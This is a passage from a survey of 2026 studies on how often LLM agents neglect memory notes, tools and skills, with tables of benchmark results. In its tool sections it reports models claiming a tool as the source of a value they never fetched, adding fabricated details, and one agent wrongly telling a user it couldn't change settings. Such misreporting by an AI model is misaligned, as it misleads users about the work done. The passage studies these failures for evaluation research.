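They also compared the memory system with plain text files, giving both groups of agents the same playing instructions. Agents with the memory system scored 50.2% on a measure of how efficiently they completed levels relative to people, while agents with text files scored 38.4%. This is better evidence that the memory system helped, since both groups played the same games. It still doesn't show how much the agents' own lookups contributed, because the memory system also inserted notes automatically and reorganised the store in the background.

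Instructions told these agents to consult memory before deciding, a standing message described the store as theirs to maintain, and the harness inserted about four related memories on each turn. With this much encouragement, the high rate is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.5 would use memory unprompted. Encouragement failed in Saha's workspace, where the instruction files mentioned memory 32 times but Claude Sonnet 5 made no calls in the voluntary run. One possible reason for the difference is that a coding agent can recover most facts by rereading the code, whereas a player of an unfamiliar game has only its own experience to consult.

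The choice of model matters as well. Qin and colleagues repeated their scheduled test on eight of the users with three different models.

| Success across all kinds of session | Qwen3.7-Plus | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, where the agent manages its own memory | 10.0% | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| MemOS, where separate software manages it | 18.1% | 22.6% | 24.2% |

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant whose agent writes and searches its own notes. It did much worse than MemOS with Qwen3.7-Plus, but better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Stronger models raised OpenClaw's scores much more than MemOS's. Better task ability alone should have raised both by similar amounts, so the difference suggests that the stronger models were also better at managing memory. The scores don't show whether they searched more often, searched more skilfully or wrote better notes. None of these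 studies measured lookup rates in the newest models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so results from older models may overstate how often the newest ones leave a store unopened.

### Notes that agents never save

An agent can search diligently and find nothing because it never saved the information. In Saha's five runs with an empty store, the agent saved at most one note per run and never created Claude Code's separate folder for the agent's own notes.

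Failing to save a note is harder to call neglect than skipping a lookup, because writing the note uses tokens now and the benefit comes in a later session that may never happen. An agent whose only goal is to finish the current task has little reason to save anything. But the note may be well worth having for the operator, who expects many sessions on the same project.

The game-playing agents show that agents can save often. Their stores accumulated 3,262 records across the 25 games, although the background process that merges and summarises memories created 22% of these. These agents could expect to need their notes on the next level of the same game, so saving would benefit them much sooner. Saha's agents also saved more once they had received notes automatically. In the long compaction experiment, for instance, the agent with a memory store tried to save eleven notes of its own.

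A missing note can be mistaken for a missed lookup, as in one case from Qin and colleagues' benchmark. In February, a user established that the assistant should acknowledge privacy-sensitive messages with a particular emoji and a reply that began with a set phrase. In October, the user mentioned that Darren, a transit coordinator in Eugene, had become a close collaborator. Four days later, the user asked the assistant to acknowledge a message from Darren in the established way.

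The OpenClaw agent searched its memory several times and read both of its notes files. Neither file mentioned Darren or the procedure, so it asked the user for the missing history and left the message unanswered. The agent failed the task despite searching its notes thoroughly, so a failed task doesn't by itself show that an agent ignored its memory. However, the agent never used the separate tool for searching the harness's transcripts of earlier sessions, which might have held the missing history.

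One response is to have software write the notes. In the benchmark, the add-on systems processed each conversation automatically when the session ended, while the agents in Hermes, Claude Code and OpenClaw kept their own notes. The add-on systems did worse than two of these three agents. In the scheduled setting, Hermes succeeded in 21.0% of sessions and Claude Code in 20.6%, compared with 14.5% for MemOS, the best add-on system. OpenClaw succeeded in 9.2%.

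This comparison isn't a fair test of who should write the notes, because Hermes and Claude Code managed their memory with Qwen3.7-Plus, while the add-on systems used the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Hermes and Claude Code also made about twice as many model calls per session. Their results show that agents can sometimes maintain a useful store, but a stronger model writing notes automatically might have done even better.

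Qin and colleagues got much better results by training a memory manager, PraxisMem, to update and search the store. It also writes notes automatically, and it succeeded in 40.8% of scheduled sessions although it started from the same Qwen3.5-9B model. But it can still leave things out. In one session, a careers consultant described a new professional network and gave two rules for status documents. The title had to begin with a set opening, and the document had to include a section on schedule impact. PraxisMem saved the details of the network but neither rule. Five days later, it searched for the procedure before the assistant wrote the next status document, but the store didn't contain it. The assistant gave the document the wrong title and called the section "Schedule Implications".

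## When memory is in front of the agent and still goes unused

An agent can have the right note in its context and still not act on it. In one run that Xu and colleagues recorded, a coding agent was repairing SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. It opened a note about faults in how the library compares sets and followed the advice on one fault. A check that had returned no answer then returned the right one. But the agent decided to leave a second fault, despite advice in the note to repair it, and the task failed.

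Logs don't directly show how an agent used a note. Xu and colleagues developed MemUse, a method that estimates this from the log of an ordinary run.

### How MemUse credits an action to a note

MemUse starts with a delivery, which occurs when one or more notes enter the model's input, either automatically or because the agent looked them up. A recorder saves the exact text of each request to the model, because the harness may shorten a note or show only a preview. If the harness inserts the same notes before every model call and an earlier copy is still visible, MemUse groups the copies and judges them once.

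MemUse next compares each note with what the agent already knew. It takes the model's input at the moment the note arrived and removes that delivery of the note. The remaining input includes the task, earlier messages, tool results and any other notes the agent could still see. MemUse labels a note "redundant" if it only repeats this material, "novel" if it adds something, and "confirming" if it settles a question the agent had already raised.

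Each note also has a credit window, the part of the run in which an action can count as a use of that note. The window opens when the note arrives and normally lasts until the run ends. It closes earlier if a later delivery replaces the earlier one, as when the agent sees a preview and then opens the full text. The window stays open even if the note drops out of the context, because the agent may still act on something it read earlier. Of the notes that agents acted on, 51.8% first influenced an action at a later step than the one where they arrived, so an evaluator who checked only the agent's next action would overstate neglect.

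A language model then judges whether each note was relevant, accurate and new, whether it influenced an action, and whether that action helped. Influence is the hardest to judge. In an example that Xu and colleagues give the judge, the agent receives a note at step 6 that a function needs a delay between retries. At step 7, it adds the delay without mentioning the note. The verdict depends on what the agent did at step 4, before it received the note.

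| The agent's action at step 4 | Information in the note | Influence on step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to add the delay | Redundant | None |
| Asked whether the retries need a delay | Confirming | Undetermined |
| Printed the function's code | Novel | Acted on |

The rule can count a note as used when it wasn't. In the third case, the agent might have thought of the delay anyway. The rule can also miss real use when a note gives general advice. Agents usually run tests without being told, so if a note recommends running them, the agent gets no credit for doing so unless some detail of what it does comes from the note.

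Software checks that the judge has read every step in the credit window before it accepts a verdict that a note had no influence. The judge could still misinterpret those steps, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often it agreed with people.

### What 8,000 runs showed

Xu and colleagues applied MemUse to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. The agent ran on GPT-6 Luna and used three memory systems. MemGovern is a fixed library of notes drawn from public discussions of software bugs, and the agent searches it on its own. Mem0 inserts notes from earlier tasks on the same project and lets the agent search for more. TencentDB Agent Memory adds general working principles and lists of available documents and skills to every model call.

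One of the two Mem0 versions tested also offered a store shared between projects, but the agent never used it, so the two versions behaved almost identically. The agent did all 500 tasks four times in each of the four configurations, for a total of 8,000 episodes, and another four times without memory.

| | MemGovern | Mem0 (two versions) | TencentDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (73.0% without memory) | 73.4% | 72.7% and 72.8% | 72.7% |
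| Increase in cost per task | 8.8% | 37.7% and 38.1% | 293.2% |
| Average share of delivered notes that were irrelevant | 84.9% | 98.6% in both | 71.5% |
| Relevant notes that went unused | 51.3% | 79.7% and 77.1% | 75.1% |
| Share of those unused notes that were novel | 58.9% | 49.5% and 48.2% | 89.5% |

Adding memory changed success rates by at most 0.4 percentage points, less than the agent's ordinary variation between runs. Costs rose in every configuration. With TencentDB, the average task cost 1.78 cents instead of 0.45 cents, mostly because the memory system made its own model calls to write and organise notes. The agent's own calls cost 37.8% more.

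Most of the non-use was justified, because most of the notes were irrelevant. The best candidates for neglect are notes that were relevant and contained information new to the agent, but had no visible effect on its actions. These made up about 30% of all relevant notes for MemGovern, 37–39% for Mem0 and 67% for TencentDB (the product of the last two rows of the table).

TencentDB's figure for unused notes is probably too high. Its block of general working principles made up almost half of its relevant notes, and the judge linked an action to the block in only 9 of 1,996 episodes. The agent may have followed those principles throughout without MemUse detecting it. If nearly all the other copies of the block counted as unused, about 52% of TencentDB's remaining relevant notes went unused, about the same as for MemGovern.

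Agents acted on 714 notes in all. The judge decided that 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference, while the effect of the other 213 was unclear. The unused notes might not have helped as often, since agents probably acted on the most promising ones. Following memory can also be riskier than these counts suggest. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined failures on tasks that the agent reliably solved without memory, and traces 52% of them to notes that the agent had followed.

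The helpful notes had little chance to raise the success rate. They appeared in 383 episodes with a test result, and 260 of those were on tasks the agent had solved in all four runs without memory. Another 79 were on tasks it had never solved without memory, and 73 of those still failed. The flat success rate is therefore weak evidence for or against neglect.

Agents acted on 15.4% of the MemGovern notes they opened in full, but on only 0.9% of the notes Mem0 inserted at the start of a task. Most of this gap comes from relevance, because 45.8% of the opened notes were relevant, compared with 2.0% of the inserted ones. Relative to the number of relevant notes, agents acted on Mem0's notes at least as often as on MemGovern's. Inserting notes automatically didn't make relevant ones easier to ignore here, although the two systems differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

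### Changing the notes to see whether the agent changes

MemUse observes runs as they happened, so it can't show what an agent would have done without a note. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the notes and measured whether performance changed. The notes were either full records of earlier successful attempts or short lessons drawn from past attempts.

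Removing the full records, or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks, made agents do much worse on most tasks. Altering the short lessons usually made little difference, even when meaningless symbols replaced them. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

ReasoningBank, one of the systems Zhao and colleagues tested, gives its agent only short lessons. On web-browsing tasks, the agent did worse without the lessons, but it did about as well with corrupted or irrelevant lessons as with the real ones. A developer who compared only the runs with and without memory would have concluded that the agent was using what the lessons said. The researchers suggest that the gain may come from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text.

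Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations for why agents ignore the lessons in their memory. First, many lessons are too vague to guide an action, so ignoring them is reasonable. Second, the model already knows enough for some tasks. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 62 out of 100 on one set of multi-step questions with intact memory and 63 to 65 with every altered version. Third, the model gives too much weight to recent events. When the researchers estimated how strongly each part of the prompt affected the model's output, the lessons had little effect compared with the agent's current attempt.

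Only the last of these is clearly neglect. Larger Qwen3 models should write better lessons for themselves, yet they were as insensitive as the smaller ones to changes in those lessons. This suggests that vague lessons aren't the whole explanation, though the comparison only included models up to 32 billion parameters, well below the size of the strongest models.

### The right value next to an outdated one

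In some tasks the agent will almost certainly fail without its memory, which makes non-use easier to detect. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built such tasks for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a typical case, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent to hold the payment. The amount changes in a later session. The customer then asks for the refund in another session without repeating the amount, and the agent succeeds only if it pays the latest figure. Without memory, agents succeeded on at most 5% of these tasks in the main experiment.

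When the memory system searched for notes similar in meaning to the request, it returned the latest value in 55 episodes. The agent, running GPT-4.1 mini, acted on that value in 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra call the remaining 45% the ignore rate.

The name is misleading, because the search often returned the old value as well, with nothing to show which was newer, so even an agent that read both notes carefully could have had no basis for choosing. It might ask the user, average the two values or choose the outdated one. Success on these tasks averaged 50% across the three domains with this kind of search. It averaged 90% when the memory system instead rewrote a summary after every session, and these summaries tended to keep only the latest value. With the full transcripts in order, success was 95–100%.

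The measurement also slightly overstates the problem, because the software counted a value as used only if that exact value appeared in the agent's tool calls. A person reviewed 100 episodes and disagreed with the software on seven, judging each time that the agent had used the value, typically in a different format.

Tasks that require several facts give better evidence of neglect, because none of the facts is outdated. Even with the full transcripts in its context, the agent left out at least one necessary value in up to half of these episodes, depending on the domain. It tended to use the facts closest to the wording of the request.

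An agent can also have a good reason not to act on a memory. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the revised refund amounts but declined to pay them without a supervisor's confirmation. It pointed out that the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages, which repeated what the customer had claimed. With full transcripts, it succeeded 75% of the time, while the three models in the main experiment reached 100%. A score based only on completed refunds would count this caution as a memory failure.

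### Preferences that agents know but don't act on

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested whether AI systems could recall a piece of information and whether they acted on it. They gave 16 systems conversations with 50 fictional users, which contained 1,000 preferences and personal facts. One user, for instance, has a pollen allergy. The "Know" test is a direct question about whether the user has any seasonal allergies. The "Act" test, in a separate session, is a request for a spring picnic location and packing list, with no mention of allergies.

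Even the best systems acted on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. When users had stated their preferences outright, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99.3% of them, but its suggestions reflected about two-thirds of those. It had the whole conversation history in its context, so a failed search can't explain the gap. GPT-4o, an older model, also had the full history and acted on about a third of what it recalled.

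The scoring may exaggerate the gap, because a response passed only if a judge found it reflected the preference better than the same model's response without memory. If a model suggests allergy tablets to everyone planning a spring picnic, its response to someone with an allergy may fail even though it is suitable. Still, the systems did worst on health preferences, where overlooking a known fact could do the most damage.

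A memory system sometimes helped the model act on what it recalled. GPT-4o mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled when given the whole history, and on 54.6% when Mem0 supplied extracted facts instead. A short list of facts may be easier to act on than a long transcript.

To find out what went wrong in the remaining cases, Feng and colleagues took 722 in which the agent with Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They repeated the Act test with the original conversation excerpt in the prompt. If the agent now passed, they attributed the original failure to retrieval. If it failed again, they stated the preference outright, for instance that the user has a pollen allergy. If the agent then passed, they called the original failure a comprehension failure, because the agent had been unable to work out the preference from the excerpt. If it still failed, they called it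 an application failure.

| How the user had expressed the preference | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied by behaviour | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All 722 cases | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

An agent can therefore pass the Know test and still not have the information when it has to act. A search based on a question about allergies will probably find the allergy, but a search based on a picnic request may not. The clearest cases of neglect are the roughly one in six in which the agent failed even though the preference was stated plainly in its context.

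### When the preference conflicts with the model's habits

Some preferences are about how the agent should work, such as how much to explain or whether to ask before acting. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, studied these with four simulated users, each of whom had 99 sessions with a personal assistant over four simulated months. At certain points the assistant had to choose a setting, such as "Terse" or "Detailed", and then reply accordingly, so Li and colleagues could score the choice and the reply separately.

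In one condition, the prompt included the correct setting and its definition. On the five hardest settings, this raised the share of correct choices from 33% to 96%. The share of good replies, which a judge scored at least 4 out of 5, rose only from 24% to 59%. For example, one assistant chose "Hide", which meant keeping its reasoning to itself, but then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:".

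Three of the five settings called for fewer words, reasons or options than the assistant normally gives. The other two required it to ask for missing information, but it tended to guess instead. In both cases, the assistant fell back on its usual way of replying.

Li and colleagues selected these five settings because agents did worst on them. In the other 25 settings, agents that had chosen correctly gave a good reply in 95% of cases. A preference in the prompt was therefore usually enough, except where it conflicted with a strong habit.

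The same experiment also provides evidence of poor retrieval. Li and colleagues sampled 334 tests of three systems that search for notes, and the search had given the assistant an applicable preference in only 7. When the harness loaded a plain notes file in full, the assistant had an applicable preference in 60 of 111 tests. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant had sent unprompted. All the stores contained the objection, but one search returned the reminder without it, and the assistant chose to keep sending unprompted messages.

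### Why question answering gives a different verdict

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* attributes most errors to retrieval. It combines three ways of storing notes with three ways of searching them and tests them on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations between two people. Depending on the combination, GPT-5 mini got 11–46% of the 1,540 questions wrong because the search didn't supply enough information. It got 4–8% wrong when at least one relevant note was in its context. Average accuracy was 57.1% with the worst search method and 77.2% with the best.

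Here, "retrieval failure" includes questions for which the store never held enough detail, as well as bad searches. Better retrieval reduces these failures, which are the larger problem, so failures to use a relevant note make up a growing share of the errors that remain. That share was about 8% with the least accurate combination and about a third with the most accurate.

The LoCoMo results agree with MemUse on how often delivered notes are irrelevant. Each search returned five notes, and between 71% and 89% of them were irrelevant, similar to the share in the coding runs. Much of the apparent dispute arises because the LoCoMo analysis classifies only wrong answers, while MemUse assesses every delivered note, including those in successful runs.

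The tasks also differ. A question usually names the information it needs, which helps both the search and the model, but in the picnic example the agent has to realise that an allergy matters before it can use the note. An agent can often answer a question by repeating a note almost word for word. To act on a note, it has to work out what the note implies and then do it, perhaps many steps later and against its usual habits. An agent also can't answer a question about a private conversation without its memory, but a coding agent can often ignore a note and reread the code.

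Good scores on memory questions may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), models that score almost perfectly on LoCoMo fall to 40–60% on *MemoryArena* (2026), where agents have to apply what they learned in earlier sessions to later tasks such as web navigation and planning. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the tasks, so it doesn't measure neglect directly.

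Results on some action tasks also suggest that the main problem is the memory system rather than the agent. *VibeMemBench* (2026) uses 111 coding tasks for which an earlier experience was known to have helped a reference model. It examines 231 cases in which a memory system did worse than no memory. In 69.3% of them, the system had found relevant history, but the useful fix was missing or buried in a long transcript. In 16.0%, the system had never stored the history, and in 13.4%, the agent had a suitable note and still failed.

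The transcripts lowered agents' success partly because they were long. Deleting random lines from some of them restored part of the lost success, almost as much as deleting lines that looked like stray instructions. Whether missing a fix buried in a transcript counts as neglect depends on how failures are classified. The LoCoMo analysis would classify it as a failure of use, because the agent had a relevant record in its context, while *VibeMemBench* attributes it to the form of the record.

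## How often agents skip the tools and skills they are given

In one test that counts skipped tool calls, 19 models skipped 12% to 29% of the calls they needed to make. Skill use varies even more. When researchers gave the same library of skills to seven combinations of harness and model, one combination opened skills in every task and three never opened any. Most tool benchmarks can't produce figures like these because they score the result of a task without recording why it failed.

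### What tool benchmarks measure

To use tools, an agent has to decide whether it needs one, choose among those in its context, search a catalogue if there are too many to show, and combine its calls to complete the task. A benchmark usually focuses on one or two of these abilities.

The best-known benchmark, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), began by testing whether models could choose among the tools they were shown. Its software breaks a model's call into parts and compares them with an accepted answer. A model gets the question wrong if it makes no call, picks the wrong tool or, for example, enters the wrong date, so the score alone doesn't show how often a model skipped a tool.

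Two other parts of BFCL come closer to measuring how often models skip tools. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that relevance detection checks whether a model makes a call when one is appropriate, and irrelevance detection checks whether it avoids making a call when none is needed. Each score means little without the other, as with recall and precision.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) also examines what models do instead of calling a tool. Each question has four prewritten responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that the model can't answer, and a direct answer. Every question requires outside information, such as live data or a database record, so the direct answer is always invented. The tool call is correct for 1,295 of the 3,652 questions, and a model that prefers the direct answer on any of these is neglecting a tool it was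 given.

The eight existing models that Ross and colleagues tested chose correctly only 43–51% of the time, but many of their errors came from choosing a tool call when they shouldn't have. They often did this when they should have asked for a missing detail. Even when a question came with no tools, they chose a tool call in 9–67% of cases, depending on the model. These models date from 2024, and they never wrote a response, because the software only checked which of the four options each model gave the highest probability. An agent on a real job might behave differently.

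WTU-Eval also tests whether a model decides correctly when to use a tool, by mixing problems that need one with problems that don't. ToolRet tests whether a search system can find the right tool for a request in a catalogue too large to show to a model, so it can't detect an agent that never searches.

Many recent benchmarks test whole jobs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. In MCP-Universe, agents use 11 real MCP servers, programs that each offer a set of tools, for jobs such as counting the rows in a database table. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports success rates on this benchmark for two 2025 models, 44.16% for GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting and 33.33% for Grok-4. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) is another large benchmark that uses real MCP servers.

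An agent can fail one of these jobs because it skipped a tool, chose the wrong one or misread the output, and it can succeed despite skipping a tool.

The multi-step tasks in BFCL have the same limitation. An agent passes only if the simulated system is in the right state and the response is acceptable at every turn. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that a model can score almost perfectly on BFCL's prepared single-call questions and still fail these tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026) ran nine open models on 160 of these tasks, with success rates from 13% to 57%.

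BFCL's fourth version also tests memory. According to *AgenticQwen* (2026), the model receives a stored snapshot of earlier information instead of the chat history, and has to retrieve and update what it needs. The store can be a set of labelled entries, a database that the model searches by meaning, or a running summary. In *Critical-State RL* (2026), Gemma-4-26B averaged 38.1% across the three types of store, scoring 28.4% with the searchable database and 49.0% with the summary.

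The model could fail a question on these memory tests because it never searched, worded its search badly, or never saved the fact. Training it to save and search better raised its average score to 52.7%, so it probably failed some questions because it used its memory poorly. That score is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of five training mixtures.

### Scoring one missed call

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates skipped calls from other failures. It has 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't, divided equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each field has nine tools. In the tasks that need a tool, it returns an invented value that differs from what a model is likely to remember, so a model that relies on its memory gets the answer wrong.

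Suppose a user asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio. The model remembers a ratio of about 28, but the tool will return 34.6.

| What the model does | Label |
|---|---|
| Answers 28 without calling the tool | Tool skipped |
| Calls the tool, receives 34.6 and answers 28 | Result ignored |
| Calls the tool, answers 34.6 and adds a date that the tool didn't supply | Output fabricated |
| Calls the tool and answers 34.6 | Correct |

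A benchmark that checked only the number would mark the first two responses wrong without distinguishing them. BFCL's single-call questions check the call and not the final answer, so they would catch the skipped call but accept the other three responses.

*ToolFailBench* uses simple code to look for a tool call in the log and then check the answer. Two language models also label the log independently, and the majority of the three labels decides. All three should agree on the skipped call in this example, because the log shows directly whether the tool was called. Across the benchmark, they agreed on whether the model had skipped the tool about 89% of the time, which is surprisingly low.

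### How often models skip a needed call

Soni ran each of the 19 models once on all 1,000 tasks. The table shows eight of the models. Each task that needs a tool counts as one opportunity, so a model's tool recall is roughly 100% minus the share of those tasks where it skipped the tool.

| Model | Skipped a needed tool | Ignored the result | Called an unneeded tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
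| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

On tasks that needed a tool, 18 of the 19 models failed most often by skipping it. Apart from the two Llama models, none ignored the tool's result in more than 5.5% of these tasks. Models are therefore much more reliable at using a result they have just requested than at acting on a stored note. Using the result is easier in these tasks because it directly answers the user's question.

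These skip rates are high given that the prompt included instructions on when to call a tool, but some of the skips may have been unintentional. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on almost every question that didn't need one, so it is unlikely to have deliberately skipped tools on a fifth of the questions that needed them. Soni counts a tool as skipped whenever the log contains no valid call, which would include failed attempts at a call. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also have cut off some models that reason at length before acting.

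Soni also ran two older models that made no valid calls, and left them out of the ranking. Several of their answers named a tool as the source of a plausible value, although the log contained no call. The software that reads the model's output may have missed some real calls by one of them, Mistral 7B.

The Llama models' overuse also appears outside this benchmark. On BFCL's irrelevance questions, Ross and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B refrained from calling a tool only 36.5% of the time, compared with 61.1% for Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size. In Soni's test, Qwen2.5-72B made no unneeded calls but skipped 18.6% of the needed ones. These results suggest that size alone doesn't determine how readily a model uses tools.

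Other studies found that overuse was at least as large a problem. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested agents in 18 simulated environments that mix tasks needing a tool with tasks the model can do alone. They cut 38% of the tool calls, and accuracy fell by only 1.7%. Wu and colleagues found that several models used a calculator on almost every problem in one arithmetic set, even when they could solve it unaided or the calculator made their answer worse. In another of their tests, GPT-5.5 made some unnecessary calls and also skipped some that it needed.

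Whether a call is needed also depends on the model, since a strong model can solve some arithmetic problems that a weak one can't. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore judges each model against its own ability. Models made the wrong decision about using a tool on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic questions and on 30.8–41.8% of a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These figures include unnecessary calls as well as missed ones, so the rate of neglect must be lower.

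### Finding a skill in a crowded library

An agent with many skills may fail to find the one it needs. In August 2026, *Demystifying Agent Skills* gave agents libraries of 5 to 100 skills, always including those that matched the task. With 100 skills, agents accessed 54–74% of the matching ones on average, depending on the condition.

They also accessed many skills that didn't match. As the library grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of accessed skills that matched the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell to 0.7%. With so few matches among the skills it accessed, the agent could hardly have reached more than half of the matching skills without accessing most of the library. Some of this "use" was therefore probably a command that listed or searched every file, rather than the agent reading a procedure and following it.

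The agents' success rate was 36.4% with the smallest libraries and 39.3% with the largest. Overlooking skills therefore did little visible harm, perhaps because related skills offered some of the same help.

To test finding a skill separately from doing the work, the researchers also asked agents only to pick the useful skills. On average, 70.0% of their choices were correct with 5 skills and 63.7% with 100. Similarity between skills led to more wrong choices than the size of the library did. When the other skills resembled the right one, only 31.9% of GPT-5.4's choices from a library of 100 were correct.

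The 10.0% of skill runs in which the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance come from a different experiment in the same study, which compared 528 sets of three runs. In each set, one run had no earlier experience to draw on, one had a cleaned-up record of earlier attempts, and one had a skill written from those attempts. The 10.0% includes agents that followed a skill badly, so the share that ignored one must be smaller. The model that judged the runs gave the same label to 0.8% of the runs without earlier experience, which had no skill to ignore, so a few of the labels are wrong.

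The judge also recorded how each skill affected the work. In 65.7% of the runs with a skill, the skill gave the agent a usable procedure, and in 4.5% it supplied missing knowledge. In the other 29.8%, the skill warned the agent about a pitfall, wasn't used in any meaningful way, or made the work worse. So skills went unused in at most about 30% of these runs. Researchers had written the skills from earlier attempts at selected tasks, so an ordinary library would probably be less relevant.

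### Skills in smart-contract audits

*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) reported a test of 83 skills that people had already published for real use. The skills were for finding faults in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, so a fault can let an attacker steal it. Agents carried out 40 audits, which contained 120 known vulnerabilities. They saw the name and description of every skill, but nobody told them to use any.

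| Harness and model | Audits in which it opened a skill | Different skills opened | Vulnerabilities found without skills | Found with skills available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 | 27 | 79 | 97 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 of 40 | 2 | 47 | 50 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 | 6 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 40 | 2 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 40 | 0 | 62 | 64 |
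| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 0 | 34 | 32 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 0 | 32 | 29 |

GPT-5.5 opened skills in every audit, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none in the same harness, so the difference can't come from the harness. Gao and colleagues conclude that it comes mainly from the model's capability. But Claude Opus 4.8 found the second-highest number of vulnerabilities without skills and never opened a skill, while the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash opened skills in 13 audits. Whether a model opens skills may therefore depend more on its habits than on its capability.

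Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 only in Codex, so the harness could still have some influence. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 loaded at least one skill in most of the runs by Liu and colleagues, so Claude models don't always avoid skills.

The skills clearly helped GPT-5.5. Gao and colleagues repeated its test twice, and the number of vulnerabilities it found again rose substantially with skills available, from 79 to 95 and from 78 to 100. They ran the other combinations only once. The three combinations that never opened a skill found 2 more, 2 fewer and 3 fewer vulnerabilities when skills were available. Because results can change by that much without the agent reading a skill's instructions, the gains of 3 for Gemini and 5 for GLM are weak evidence that the skills helped them.

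Opus 4.8 may well be a case of neglect, since it missed almost half the vulnerabilities while ignoring skills that helped another model find more. Proving this would require runs in which Opus had to use the skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might not have benefited from them, because a weaker model may be unable to carry out a skill's recommendations.

The skills that GPT-5.5 left unopened should not be counted as neglected, because many of the 83 skills covered the same topics. For instance, 41 dealt with reentrancy, a fault that lets an attacker call a contract again before it has finished an earlier operation. GPT-5.5 read about three skills per audit and often chose a new one to suit the code it had reached.

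Opening a skill also didn't always visibly change an agent's work. Gao and colleagues compared each audit in which an agent opened a skill with the same audit without skills. For GPT-5.5, they linked skills to the use of Slither, a program that scans contracts for faults, in 18 of the 40 audits, and to checklists in 15. GLM-5.1 opened its skills only after it had explored much of the code, and the skills had no consistent visible effect on its work.

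Two of the three combinations that never opened a skill still worked in a measurably different way when skills were available. Unless this was chance, the skills' names and descriptions alone changed how they worked.

### When the agent already has the right suggestion

An agent may skip a tool because it doesn't know which one to use. Hwang and colleagues tested this while studying "tool graph memory", a record of which tools followed which in agents' earlier successful tasks, which software uses to suggest the next tool. In October 2026, they reported that these suggestions rarely improved results significantly. In one version of the test, they replaced the suggestions with the correct next tool at every turn.

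The tasks came from ToolSandbox, a simulated phone assistant with 34 tools. The agents did better when given correct suggestions, but they still failed many tasks. Hwang and colleagues classified 138 of these failures, labeling each with the earliest mistake that fitted.

| Cause of failure | Mistral Small 3.2 | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-E4B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made no call when one was needed | 10 | 35 | 14 | 59 |
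| Made an unnecessary call | 14 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Chose the wrong tool | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Skipped a step that had to come first | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Gave the tool the wrong details | 19 | 9 | 16 | 44 |

Missing calls caused 43% of the failures, while wrong choices of tool almost disappeared. More than half of the missing calls came from gpt-oss-20b. For the other two models together, missing calls caused 27% of failures, fewer than wrong details did.

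In a run from another part of the study, a user asked Mistral Small to restore access to the phone's location. The agent tried to turn on the location service but got an error because the phone was in low-battery mode. The software then suggested the tool that changes low-battery mode, which was the right one to call next. The agent gave up without calling it, apologised, and told the user that it couldn't change the phone's settings.

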